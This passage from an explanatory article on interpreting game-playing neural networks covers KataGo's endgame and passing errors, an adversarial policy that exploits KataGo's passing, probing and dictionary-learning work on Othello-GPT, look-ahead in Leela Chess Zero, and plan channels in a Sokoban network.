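| Puzzles with clearer borders | 22 | 35.5% | 40.9% | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Perfect games | 126 | 78.4% | 84.0% | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Smaller endgames | 371 | 95.8% | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The last two sets are easier because many of their positions have four to ten winning moves, whereas the puzzles have only one or two. KataGo also played against the solver, using the strong network and 500 visits per move. It kept the win in 90.8% of the games from the perfect-game positions and in all the games from the smaller endgames.

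More search didn't reliably correct the mistakes. As Husna and Müller raised the limit from 100 visits to 102,400, the strong network's success rate first rose and then fell. In one puzzle, the only winning move is K1, but after 25,600 visits nearly all of the search had gone to a losing move, and KataGo rated White's chances below 40% whatever White played. In another, it gave winning and losing moves similarly high ratings.

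KataGo also had trouble ranking moves by size. In the smaller endgames where the solver could identify a move with the largest local gain, the strong network without search always chose a winning move, but it chose one with the largest gain only 72.8% of the time. It did especially poorly on long corridors of similar value, where it often chose a simple capture worth slightly less.

These errors concern points the players are still contesting, so they aren't failures to count the score on a finished board. But they show that KataGo's estimate can be too coarse to detect a one-point difference, even when that point decides the game.

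### Passing when the count says otherwise

To pass correctly, a player has to know whether any move would improve the final score and, if the opponent has just passed, the score of the current position. In the diagram above, Black is winning with correct play but would lose if both players passed now.

The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained against KataGo exploited this difference on a full-size board. It secured one corner and left scattered stones in the much larger area that KataGo surrounded. KataGo could have captured those stones but passed. The adversary then passed too, and its stones prevented most of KataGo's area from counting. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games when KataGo played without search. Its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's.

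In a separate set of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, it always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, and on average it predicted a win by 134.5 points. It was actually one move away from losing by an average of 86.26 points.

Some people suggested that KataGo was following the human custom of removing doomed stones by agreement. Wang and colleagues reject this explanation because they had switched off KataGo's features for that custom and used rules it had trained under. Those rules automatically remove doomed stones only from areas that a program can prove are safe even if their owner keeps passing. KataGo's area didn't qualify, and neither does Black's in the diagram.

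KataGo's forecast makes more sense as an estimate of what would happen if play continued. When Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing until its only legal moves were inside territory proven safe, it won all 1,000 games against the same adversary. The forecast was right that KataGo could win, but it did not account for the fact that passing would lose the game.

The adversary's own six-block network predicted the outcome much better, with a mean squared error of 3.18 compared with 49,742 for KataGo's network. These figures correspond to typical errors of about 2 and 223 points. A small network can therefore predict the literal score in such positions, at least after training on many of them. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo failed because the games looked so different from its own.

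A small amount of search corrected the error. The adversary won 15.3% of games when KataGo used eight simulations per move and none when it used 32 or more. Once the search tries two consecutive passes, ordinary code scores the board and reveals the loss, whereas the danger to a large ring may not show up until much later. Without search, an older 20-block KataGo network lost every game to a program that played random legal moves, and the ban on passing stopped those losses.

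However, the ban is not a correct passing rule. In a *seki*, two opposing groups share their last liberties, and whoever plays there first loses stones. Wang and colleagues describe a position where ordinary KataGo passes and wins by 8.5 points. With the ban, it has to play in the seki, so it loses its stones there and the game by 25.5 points.

### Separating a count from an estimate

Wu thinks Leela Zero almost certainly computes something close to territory, but probably weighted by how certain each area is. One way to write this is

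$$v \approx 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sum_p \bar o(p) - k}{\sigma}\right) - 1,$$

where $\bar o(p)$ is the expected owner of point $p$ on the scale from $-1$ to $+1$, $\sigma$ is the uncertainty in the total and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An exact count would give $+1$ whenever Black was ahead after komi and $-1$ whenever White was. The two agree when one player is far ahead, so a useful test needs boards where a point or two decides the game.

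Variations on the diagram provide them. KataGo can play on the 9×9 board, and Leela Zero would need similar positions on a full-size one.

| Position, with komi 7.5 | Result if both pass now | Result with correct play |
|---|---|---|
| No white stone at a1 | Black by 1.5 | Black by 1.5 |
| No white stone at a1; White has e1, Black has d1 and d2 | White by 0.5 | White by 0.5 |
| White stone at a1, Black to move | White by 14.5 | Black by 1.5 |

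An exact count should switch from a certain win to a certain loss between the first two boards. A small change would suggest an estimate that is still uncertain, but a large change wouldn't rule out an estimate, which could be almost certain on a settled board. To tell them apart, the researcher could add a spot on each side where the opponent has a threat that the owner can answer. If the threats are equal in size and don't change the result with correct play, an exact count should stay the same, while a weighted estimate should move towards zero. Positions from Husna and Müller's perfect games would suit this test because the solver provides the correct result.

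The third board shows whether the network distinguishes the present score from the likely final one. The network should rate Black's position as winning before a pass and losing after it. Leela Zero can detect a pass because two consecutive positions in its input are identical, and KataGo has a separate input for recent passes.

Changing komi gives a finer measurement without moving any stones. On the first board, Black is nine points ahead before komi, so if a network counts exactly, its predicted winner should switch abruptly when komi passes nine. KataGo takes komi as a number. Leela Zero doesn't, but its two colour planes also indicate who receives the 7.5 points, and people have given them fractional values to imitate a smaller komi. Wu recalls that the smaller networks often responded sensibly but some of the later, larger ones gave nonsensical results, so the method would need checking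 on each network.

Patching could then show whether the value depends on a territory map. Suppose a probe finds channels that predict who will own each point, and the researcher changes them so that a region of five points switches from Black to White. The difference in territory changes by ten points, so the value should fall by as much as it does when komi rises by ten. Switching any other five-point region would have the same effect if the network counts territory exactly, but if it computes a weighted estimate, the effect should be smaller for regions where the network's ownership prediction was already uncertain.

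## What has been worked out in Othello, chess and Sokoban networks

Researchers have explained more of the inner workings of networks for simpler board games than of Leela Zero. The best-studied of these networks is Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only to predict legal moves in Othello. Its task is the most similar to identifying legal moves in Go, although the two games have very different rules.

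### A rule about straight lines

Othello players take turns placing discs on empty squares of an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a straight, unbroken line of one or more enemy discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, horizontally, vertically or diagonally. The player then flips the trapped discs to her colour. In each of the three separate examples below, Black (X) wants to play at the square marked a.

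```
    a b c d e f g h
    . O O O X . . .    legal: turns over b, c and d
    . O O . X . . .    not legal: there is a gap at d
    . O O O O O O O    not legal: no black disc at the far end
```

In Othello, a move at square $p$ is legal if, for one of the eight directions $d$ and some $n \ge 1$, the squares $p+d, \dots, p+nd$ hold enemy discs and $p+(n+1)d$ holds one of the player's own. On an 8×8 board, $n$ can't exceed six. There are 1,036 possible patterns of square, direction and length, with at most 19 for any one square, so a program could check them all.

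### Working out the board from the moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues introduced Othello-GPT in *Emergent World Representations* (2022) and trained it on 20 million games. Its only input is the list of moves so far, not the board. A single move can flip discs on the other side of the board, so a disc may change colour several times during a game.

Othello-GPT was trained on games of random legal moves, so the best possible prediction gives every legal move the same probability and every illegal move none. This avoids a problem in studying Go networks, which assign almost no probability to either illegal moves or bad ones. Othello-GPT's top choice is illegal in only about 0.01% of positions.

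Li and colleagues trained probes to read the state of each square from an Othello network's activations. Linear probes for black, white and empty had an error rate of 20.4%, compared with 1.7% for probes with a hidden layer. The probes with a hidden layer didn't work on a network with random weights. Li and colleagues then adjusted the activations until the probe's output matched a different board. The network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the new board, even when no real game could have reached that board, so the network uses the information the probe reads to predict moves.

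In 2023, Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* explained why linear probes had done so badly. Nanda had noticed neurons that were active on every other move. One of them detected a white disc at d1 and a black one at e2 on odd moves, and the same discs with their colours swapped on even moves. The network was representing each disc as "mine" or "theirs", from the point of view of the player to move. The direction that encodes black on one move therefore encodes white on the next, so no linear probe for black and white can work on both odd and even moves.

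With the new labels, linear probes became almost perfect, and changing the board became much simpler too. If $h$ is the activation and $w_s$ is the direction of length one that separates "mine" from "theirs" at square $s$, then

$$h' = h - 2\,(h \cdot w_s)\,w_s$$

reverses the disc's ownership and leaves everything perpendicular to $w_s$ unchanged. In Nanda's examples, this single change after layer 4 was enough to make the network predict moves for the altered board. Nanda considers the intervention the weakest part of the study, since it needed some tuning and he tried it only on selected cases.

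The main lesson for Go is that probe labels may need to be relative to the player to move. Leela Zero's input planes already sort the stones this way, so a probe for "Black's chain is in atari" could fail where one for "my chain is in atari" succeeds.

### Many small rules

Being able to read the board state from an Othello network doesn't explain how the network computes that state or uses it to determine the legal moves. Researchers who examined both steps in 2024 concluded that the network probably relies on many independent rules of thumb, and described it as "a bag of heuristics" (cited in Zhang, 2026, *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*).

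One neuron in the second layer implements such a rule. It is active if a player has just moved at a4 and there are discs at b4 and c4, and it shifts the network's representation of b4, c4 and d4 towards "theirs". This is a reasonable guess, because the move may well have flipped those discs. But the rule doesn't depend on the discs' colours, so it is sometimes wrong and later layers have to correct the result. It also applies only to that part of that row, so the same pattern elsewhere on the board needs another neuron.

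The rules for legal moves are more exact. In the middle and later layers, the researchers found 610 neurons that each detect a set of flanking patterns, all of which make the same square legal. These neurons had F1 scores above 0.99, where 1 is perfect. The F1 score combines how often a neuron is right when active with the share of relevant cases it detects. Detectors of this quality in three layers covered 75.2% of the 1,036 patterns. With an F1 threshold of 0.9 and fewer restrictions on which neurons counted, coverage rose to 90.6%.

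Switching off the detectors in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the corresponding move by an average of only 1.5%, while switching off those in the last layer raised it by 15%. The researchers suspect that the last layer evens out the probabilities, because training on random games rewards giving every legal move the same probability. The small effect in the earlier layers could mean that several neurons support each move, but another mechanism could also be involved. The researchers couldn't rule out that the network also has a compact algorithm.

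Othello-GPT's architecture gives some reason to expect rules of thumb. A person follows a game by updating the board after each move. Othello-GPT can't do this, because it finishes computing each board only around layer 4 or 5, too late for the early layers to use it in computing the next one. Those layers can use only partial results from earlier moves, such as the output of a rule that is usually right.

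### Circuits built from dictionary features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes a circuit of neurons hard to interpret. A *sparse autoencoder* tries to separate them. It is a small extra network that rewrites each activation $x$ as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i,$$

where the $d_i$ are thousands of fixed directions, which together form a dictionary, and training keeps most of the coefficients $f_i$ at zero for any one input. Ideally, each direction, or *feature*, stands for one thing, such as "the disc at c3 is mine".

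He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, used dictionaries to trace circuits in a six-layer Othello network with 1.2 million parameters. They trained a dictionary on the output of each attention layer and each MLP, the block of neurons that follows an attention layer. Most of the calculation between earlier and later features is linear, so they could split a feature's activation into contributions from earlier features without patching. In the MLPs, they did this by treating the degree to which each neuron was switched on as a constant.

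A trace of one Othello game shows how the network registers that a disc has changed colour. Three features in the first attention layer represent the last three moves, which lie on one line, and attention heads add which player made each move. The second layer's MLP combines the three features, roughly like a logical AND, into one indicating that the middle disc is now "mine". Features in the last layer mark particular squares as legal and directly raise the scores of those moves.

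These are selected examples, and He and colleagues don't claim that they describe the network in general. The three largest contributors to another feature accounted for only a small part of its activation, although most of the other contributors had similar meanings. The approximation for the MLPs is also imperfect. When He and colleagues listed the five most important inputs to each of 180 features, the overlap between their list and one from direct patching averaged 0.68, where 1 means identical lists.

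Zhang applied a newer version of the method to a six-layer transformer trained on about 5.7 million random games of 6×6 Othello. In positions with $k$ legal moves, an average of 99.62% of the network's top $k$ predictions were legal. A linear probe that classified squares as "mine", "theirs" or "empty" reached 98.0% accuracy, compared with 75.5% for black, white and empty.

Zhang then trained two dictionaries of 8,192 features for each layer, a sparse autoencoder and a *transcoder*. The transcoder replaces the MLP, so it represents what the MLP computes instead of the activations passing through the layer. Accuracy stayed at 99.3% or higher when a dictionary replaced any one layer's activations or MLP. The dictionaries therefore lost very little of the information that matters for legal moves, which researchers can rarely say about dictionaries for large language models.

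To find out what the features meant, Zhang described each position with about 700 yes-or-no statements, such as "the latest move was at square 18", and fitted a decision tree for each feature to predict when it was active. The table gives the share of features whose tree had an F1 score above 0.99.

| Layer | Transcoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.1% | 35.8% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 28.2% |
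| 2 | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| 3 | 4.9% | 15.4% |
| 4 | 4.1% | 10.2% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 6.8% |

The early features represent facts such as which squares are still empty. According to Zhang, the last three layers compute which moves are legal, so the explanation is weakest for the layers that matter most for legality.

Part of the reason may be that the list of statements is incomplete. Zhang estimates that it lacks the right concepts for 13% to 20% of the features. None of the statements described in the thesis marks a flanked line starting from a particular empty square, which is the pattern that the 610 neurons in the larger network detected. A 6×6 board has only 360 such patterns, and adding them to the list would show whether the later layers really use more complicated representations.

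Zhang also tested six interventions on a single game. In one, he swapped the activations of two first-layer features, one for "the latest move was at 32" and one for "the latest move was at 18". The total probability of the moves that were legal only after the real move fell from 12.7% to 0.2%, while the probability of the move that would have been legal only after the other one rose from 0.05% to 14.1%. In another, switching off one second-layer feature early in the game raised the total probability of all legal moves from 75.1% to 91.4%. The feature had been adding to the probability of illegal moves, which is the kind of error a misapplied rule of thumb would cause.

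### Why Go needs more than a list of patterns

The Othello results don't show that a Go network would learn legality in the same way.

| | Othello-GPT | Leela Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes that decide legality | Straight lines | Chains of any shape |
| How many there are | 1,036 | 36,446 for chains of ten stones alone |
| Does the input show the board? | No | Yes |
| Do the same weights apply at every point? | No | Yes |
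| Moves in the training data | Random | Chosen by a search |

A few hundred neurons can cover nearly all the flanking patterns in Othello, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn anything more general. Go has too many possible chains for a list of that size. Leela Zero's errors with large groups are consistent with either a collection of detectors for common shapes or a relay with too few layers to span the group.

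The method that identified the 610 neurons could help decide whether Leela Zero has a collection of patterns or a relay. A researcher could score each of the network's channels as a detector of atari, separately for chains of different lengths and shapes. If the network has a collection of patterns, different channels should do well on different shapes. If it has a relay, the same channels should work for many shapes, and longer chains should need later blocks.

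### Looking two moves ahead in chess

Othello-GPT learned to play legally but not well, whereas Leela Chess Zero, Leela Zero's sister project, plays chess at a very high level. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* studies a 15-layer transformer version with 109 million parameters. Without search, this network has a rating above 2,600 on the chess website Lichess. It has separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can patch one square at a time.

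Jenner and colleagues wanted positions that the network was unlikely to solve by recognising a familiar pattern. They started with 900,000 puzzles, discarded those that a weaker version could solve and kept 22,500 that the full network got right. In one, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White moves a rook to h4 for checkmate. The sacrifice makes sense only because of the rook move two turns later.

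The researchers also used the weaker network to create minimal pairs, by looking for small changes to a position that greatly affected the strong network's preferred move but hardly affected the weak one's. Patching then shows which activations account for the difference between the two networks. The same method could work in Go, where the Leela Zero project has published networks of many sizes. Pairs that affect its 40-block network but not a 15-block version would probably include many ladders.

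Three kinds of evidence pointed to look-ahead, the first of which came from patching single squares. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most important of the other squares, excluding the first move's destination and where the two boards differed, lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average.

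The second concerned how information gets from one move to the other. One attention head in layer 12 often copies information from the third move's destination to the first move's. Blocking this connection, one number out of about 1.5 million, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads follow the movement of knights, bishops or rooks. When Jenner and colleagues blocked the relevant piece's heads from carrying information out of the third move's destination, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles.

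A probe trained to predict the third move from the activations was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

The patching results count against a simple version of the idea that the network has memorised tactical patterns several moves long, because it could recognise a pattern and recommend the first move without storing anything special on the square where the third one lands. But the results don't show that the network has a procedure for working out the consequences of arbitrary moves. Jenner and colleagues describe look-ahead along one line of play and didn't test whether the network compares several. Their puzzles are also unusual, because in 83% of them the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest.

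Du's ladder study leaves a similar gap between locating information and explaining how the network computes it.

### When the network finds the answer and drops it

A network can also compute the right answer and still output the wrong move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examined the same chess network with a version of the logit lens. In many puzzles, which the paper calls "forgotten puzzles", the winning move was the first choice in some middle layer but not in the final output. Using almost the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, the study found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved.

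Some of these could be lucky guesses, since the middle layers play badly overall and favoring checks and captures will solve some puzzles by accident. But the forgotten puzzles also showed evidence of look-ahead, with somewhat smaller effects from patching. In 63.4% of them, the correct move still ranked first after the last attention step, so only the final MLP removed it. The network's value head rated the position after the correct move higher in 97.0% of cases.

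Of the forgotten solutions, 87.3% involve a sacrifice and 76.9% give check, but the network's final choice is a quiet move in 68.3% of cases. The study measured how strongly each layer favours concepts such as king safety and threats, and found that the late layers shift towards safety. Pushing the activations the other way led the network to solve 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. The study attributes the errors to a learned preference for safe play, which is sensible in most positions but wrong in these.

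Leela Zero could be making errors of this kind too. If its policy fails to save a large chain in atari, the network may have miscounted the liberties, or it may have counted them correctly and suppressed the saving move in a later layer. The wrong move is evidence against a liberty counter only if the count is wrong. Probing the middle blocks for the count would distinguish the two explanations, as would running the logit lens on the positions in the bug reports. Du found that some late layers lower the network's confidence in a working ladder, which is a reason to check.

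The layer where a network computes something can also depend on its inputs. Maia-3 is a chess network that imitates human players and takes their rating as an input. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, raised this input from 700 to 2,500 without changing any weights. For moves that attack the king and queen at once, the average depth of the important attention heads increased by 0.52 to 0.88 layers out of eight, depending on the piece. KataGo takes the rules and komi as inputs, so researchers should check whether a circuit found under one setting stays in the same layers under another.

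### Growing a plan in Sokoban

The closest thing to a complete explanation of a ladder comes from work on Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes through a small warehouse onto marked squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. Jenner and colleagues mention two studies from 2024 that used linear probes to find signs of look-ahead in Sokoban networks. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) then explained part of the mechanism.

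Their network is convolutional, like Leela Zero, but also recurrent, meaning it applies the same layers repeatedly and carries its internal state forward. It learned through trial and error, without a built-in search.

Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network stores its plan in channels they call *path channels*, each of which stands for a direction. A high value at a square in the "right" channel means that if a box reaches that square, the player will push it right. The whole future path of a box is therefore visible as a trail on the board.

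The convolutions between these channels extend the trail. A push to the right moves a box one square to the right, and the weights shift activity by the same amount. Let $R_t(x,y)$ be the value of the "right" channel after $t$ passes. In its simplest form, the extension is

$$R_{t+1}(x,y) = R_t(x,y) + \alpha R_t(x-1,y) + \beta R_t(x+1,y),$$

where $\alpha$ extends a path forwards from the box and $\beta$ extends one backwards from the target. Here is an idealised example with a box at a and a target at g, where the symbol > marks a planned push to the right:

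```
                  a b c d e f g
    First pass    > . . . . > .
    Second pass   > > . . > > .
    Third pass    > > > > > > .
```

If a path runs into an obstacle, the channels take negative values there. The same weights carry these negative values back along the path and erase its last few steps, so another route can develop. Taufeeque and colleagues compare this to backtracking in an ordinary search program.

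This explanation goes further than the chess one because it connects the stored plan to the individual weights that build it. But it is only a partial account of one small network. Planning a path on a grid also suits convolution unusually well, since each step of the plan corresponds to a shift of one square.

A ladder has the same property. After every four moves, the chase looks the same but is one diagonal step further on. Leela Zero could therefore look for a breaker by shifting a signal diagonally, one point per convolution, much as the Sokoban network carries negative values back from an obstacle. Channel 118 responds to breakers in ladders that run towards the lower left, so information about the breaker has to travel towards the upper right. The 3×3 weights responsible should then have large values in the middle and the lower left corner:

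```
    . . .
    . + .
    + . .
```

The middle weight keeps the signal already at a point, and the corner weight adds the signal that has reached its lower left neighbour. A researcher could look for this arrangement among the weights that connect Du's 154 combinations of layer and channel. If it is there, zeroing the corner weights in one early block should stop the signal from the most distant breakers arriving in time, while nearby breakers keep their effect. If the network instead uses a separate pattern for each distance, no single set of weights should matter in this way.

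The Sokoban network reuses its weights, so once it has learned to extend a path by one step, it can repeat that step as often as time allows. Leela Zero can't do this because each of its convolutions has separate weights. This difference matters for tracing chains, because a recurrent Go network could in principle learn a single relay step and repeat it until it had covered the longest chain on the board. Training one on liberty counts would be a useful comparison, because if it still failed on long chains, a shortage of layers couldn't be the reason.

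### The dispute over board games as testbeds

Researchers disagree about how useful this work is outside board games. The clearest argument in favour is that exact answers let researchers measure how well an interpretability method works. With a language model, nobody has a list of the features a sparse autoencoder should find, so researchers usually judge the result by looking at examples or by indirect measures such as how few features are active at once.

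Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used chess and Othello to provide such a list. For each game, they trained more than 500 sparse autoencoders on transformers that had learned from lists of moves. To calculate coverage, they found the single feature that best detects each fact about the board, such as "there is a knight on f3", and averaged the F1 scores. Their reconstruction score measures how much of the board one can recover from features that are right at least 95% of the time when active. The table gives the best results.

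| Game and score | Linear probe | Autoencoder, trained network | Autoencoder, random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Chess, reconstruction | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Othello, reconstruction | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

The autoencoders recovered most of the board, but usually not with one feature for each fact. The linear probes show that the information was present in the activations. Dictionaries with 4,096 and 8,192 features were equally good by the usual measures, but the larger ones did better on the new scores.

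Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the scores apply only to these two games and depend on which facts the researchers think to include. A network might represent the board in another sensible way and get a low score. High scores also wouldn't show that the features are useful for anything else.

Nanda argues that Othello-GPT is worth studying because it is simple enough to understand but complicated enough that nobody knows in advance what it has learned. Before his study, experts disagreed about whether it represented the board linearly, a question the result could settle. But he cautions against drawing too much from it, because Othello is far simpler than language and Othello-GPT probably has more capacity than it needs, whereas language models always have too little. Spare capacity could be one reason Othello-GPT has many separate rules.

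Erik Jenner, who led the study of look-ahead, considers his results scientifically interesting but only mildly useful for AI safety. He had hoped to learn how to describe complex algorithms inside networks at a high level, but found that he could gather good evidence of look-ahead while understanding very little about how it worked. He doubts that such a vague description would be of much direct use. A probe might be an easier way to find the parts of a network that matter for safety.

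Jenner's second reason is that he thinks Leela Chess Zero is unlikely to contain a search that could be redirected to a different goal. Much of the concern in AI safety is about systems that represent a goal explicitly and search for ways to achieve it, so that changing the goal would redirect the same search. A chess network could look ahead using chess-specific rules without representing the goal of winning anywhere. Studying Leela may therefore reveal little about the systems people worry about.

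These objections are persuasive against treating chess look-ahead as a model of dangerous planning, but they have less force against using games to test methods. If a method can't recover known facts from a small network, there is little reason to trust it on a large one, where nobody can check its results. Success is less informative, because a method that works on Othello might still fail on language. The forgotten puzzles are similarly useful because they give a verified example of a network whose output doesn't reveal something it has computed, though they don't show how common this is in other systems.

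Go could provide a harder test than either game in the benchmark. The positions of the stones would be too easy, since Leela Zero receives them as inputs. But a dictionary for one of its middle blocks could be scored on atari, liberty counts up to three and ladder breakers, all of which the network has to compute. Reporting the scores separately for short and long chains would also show whether a feature that seems to represent atari still does so on the large groups that Leela Zero misjudges.
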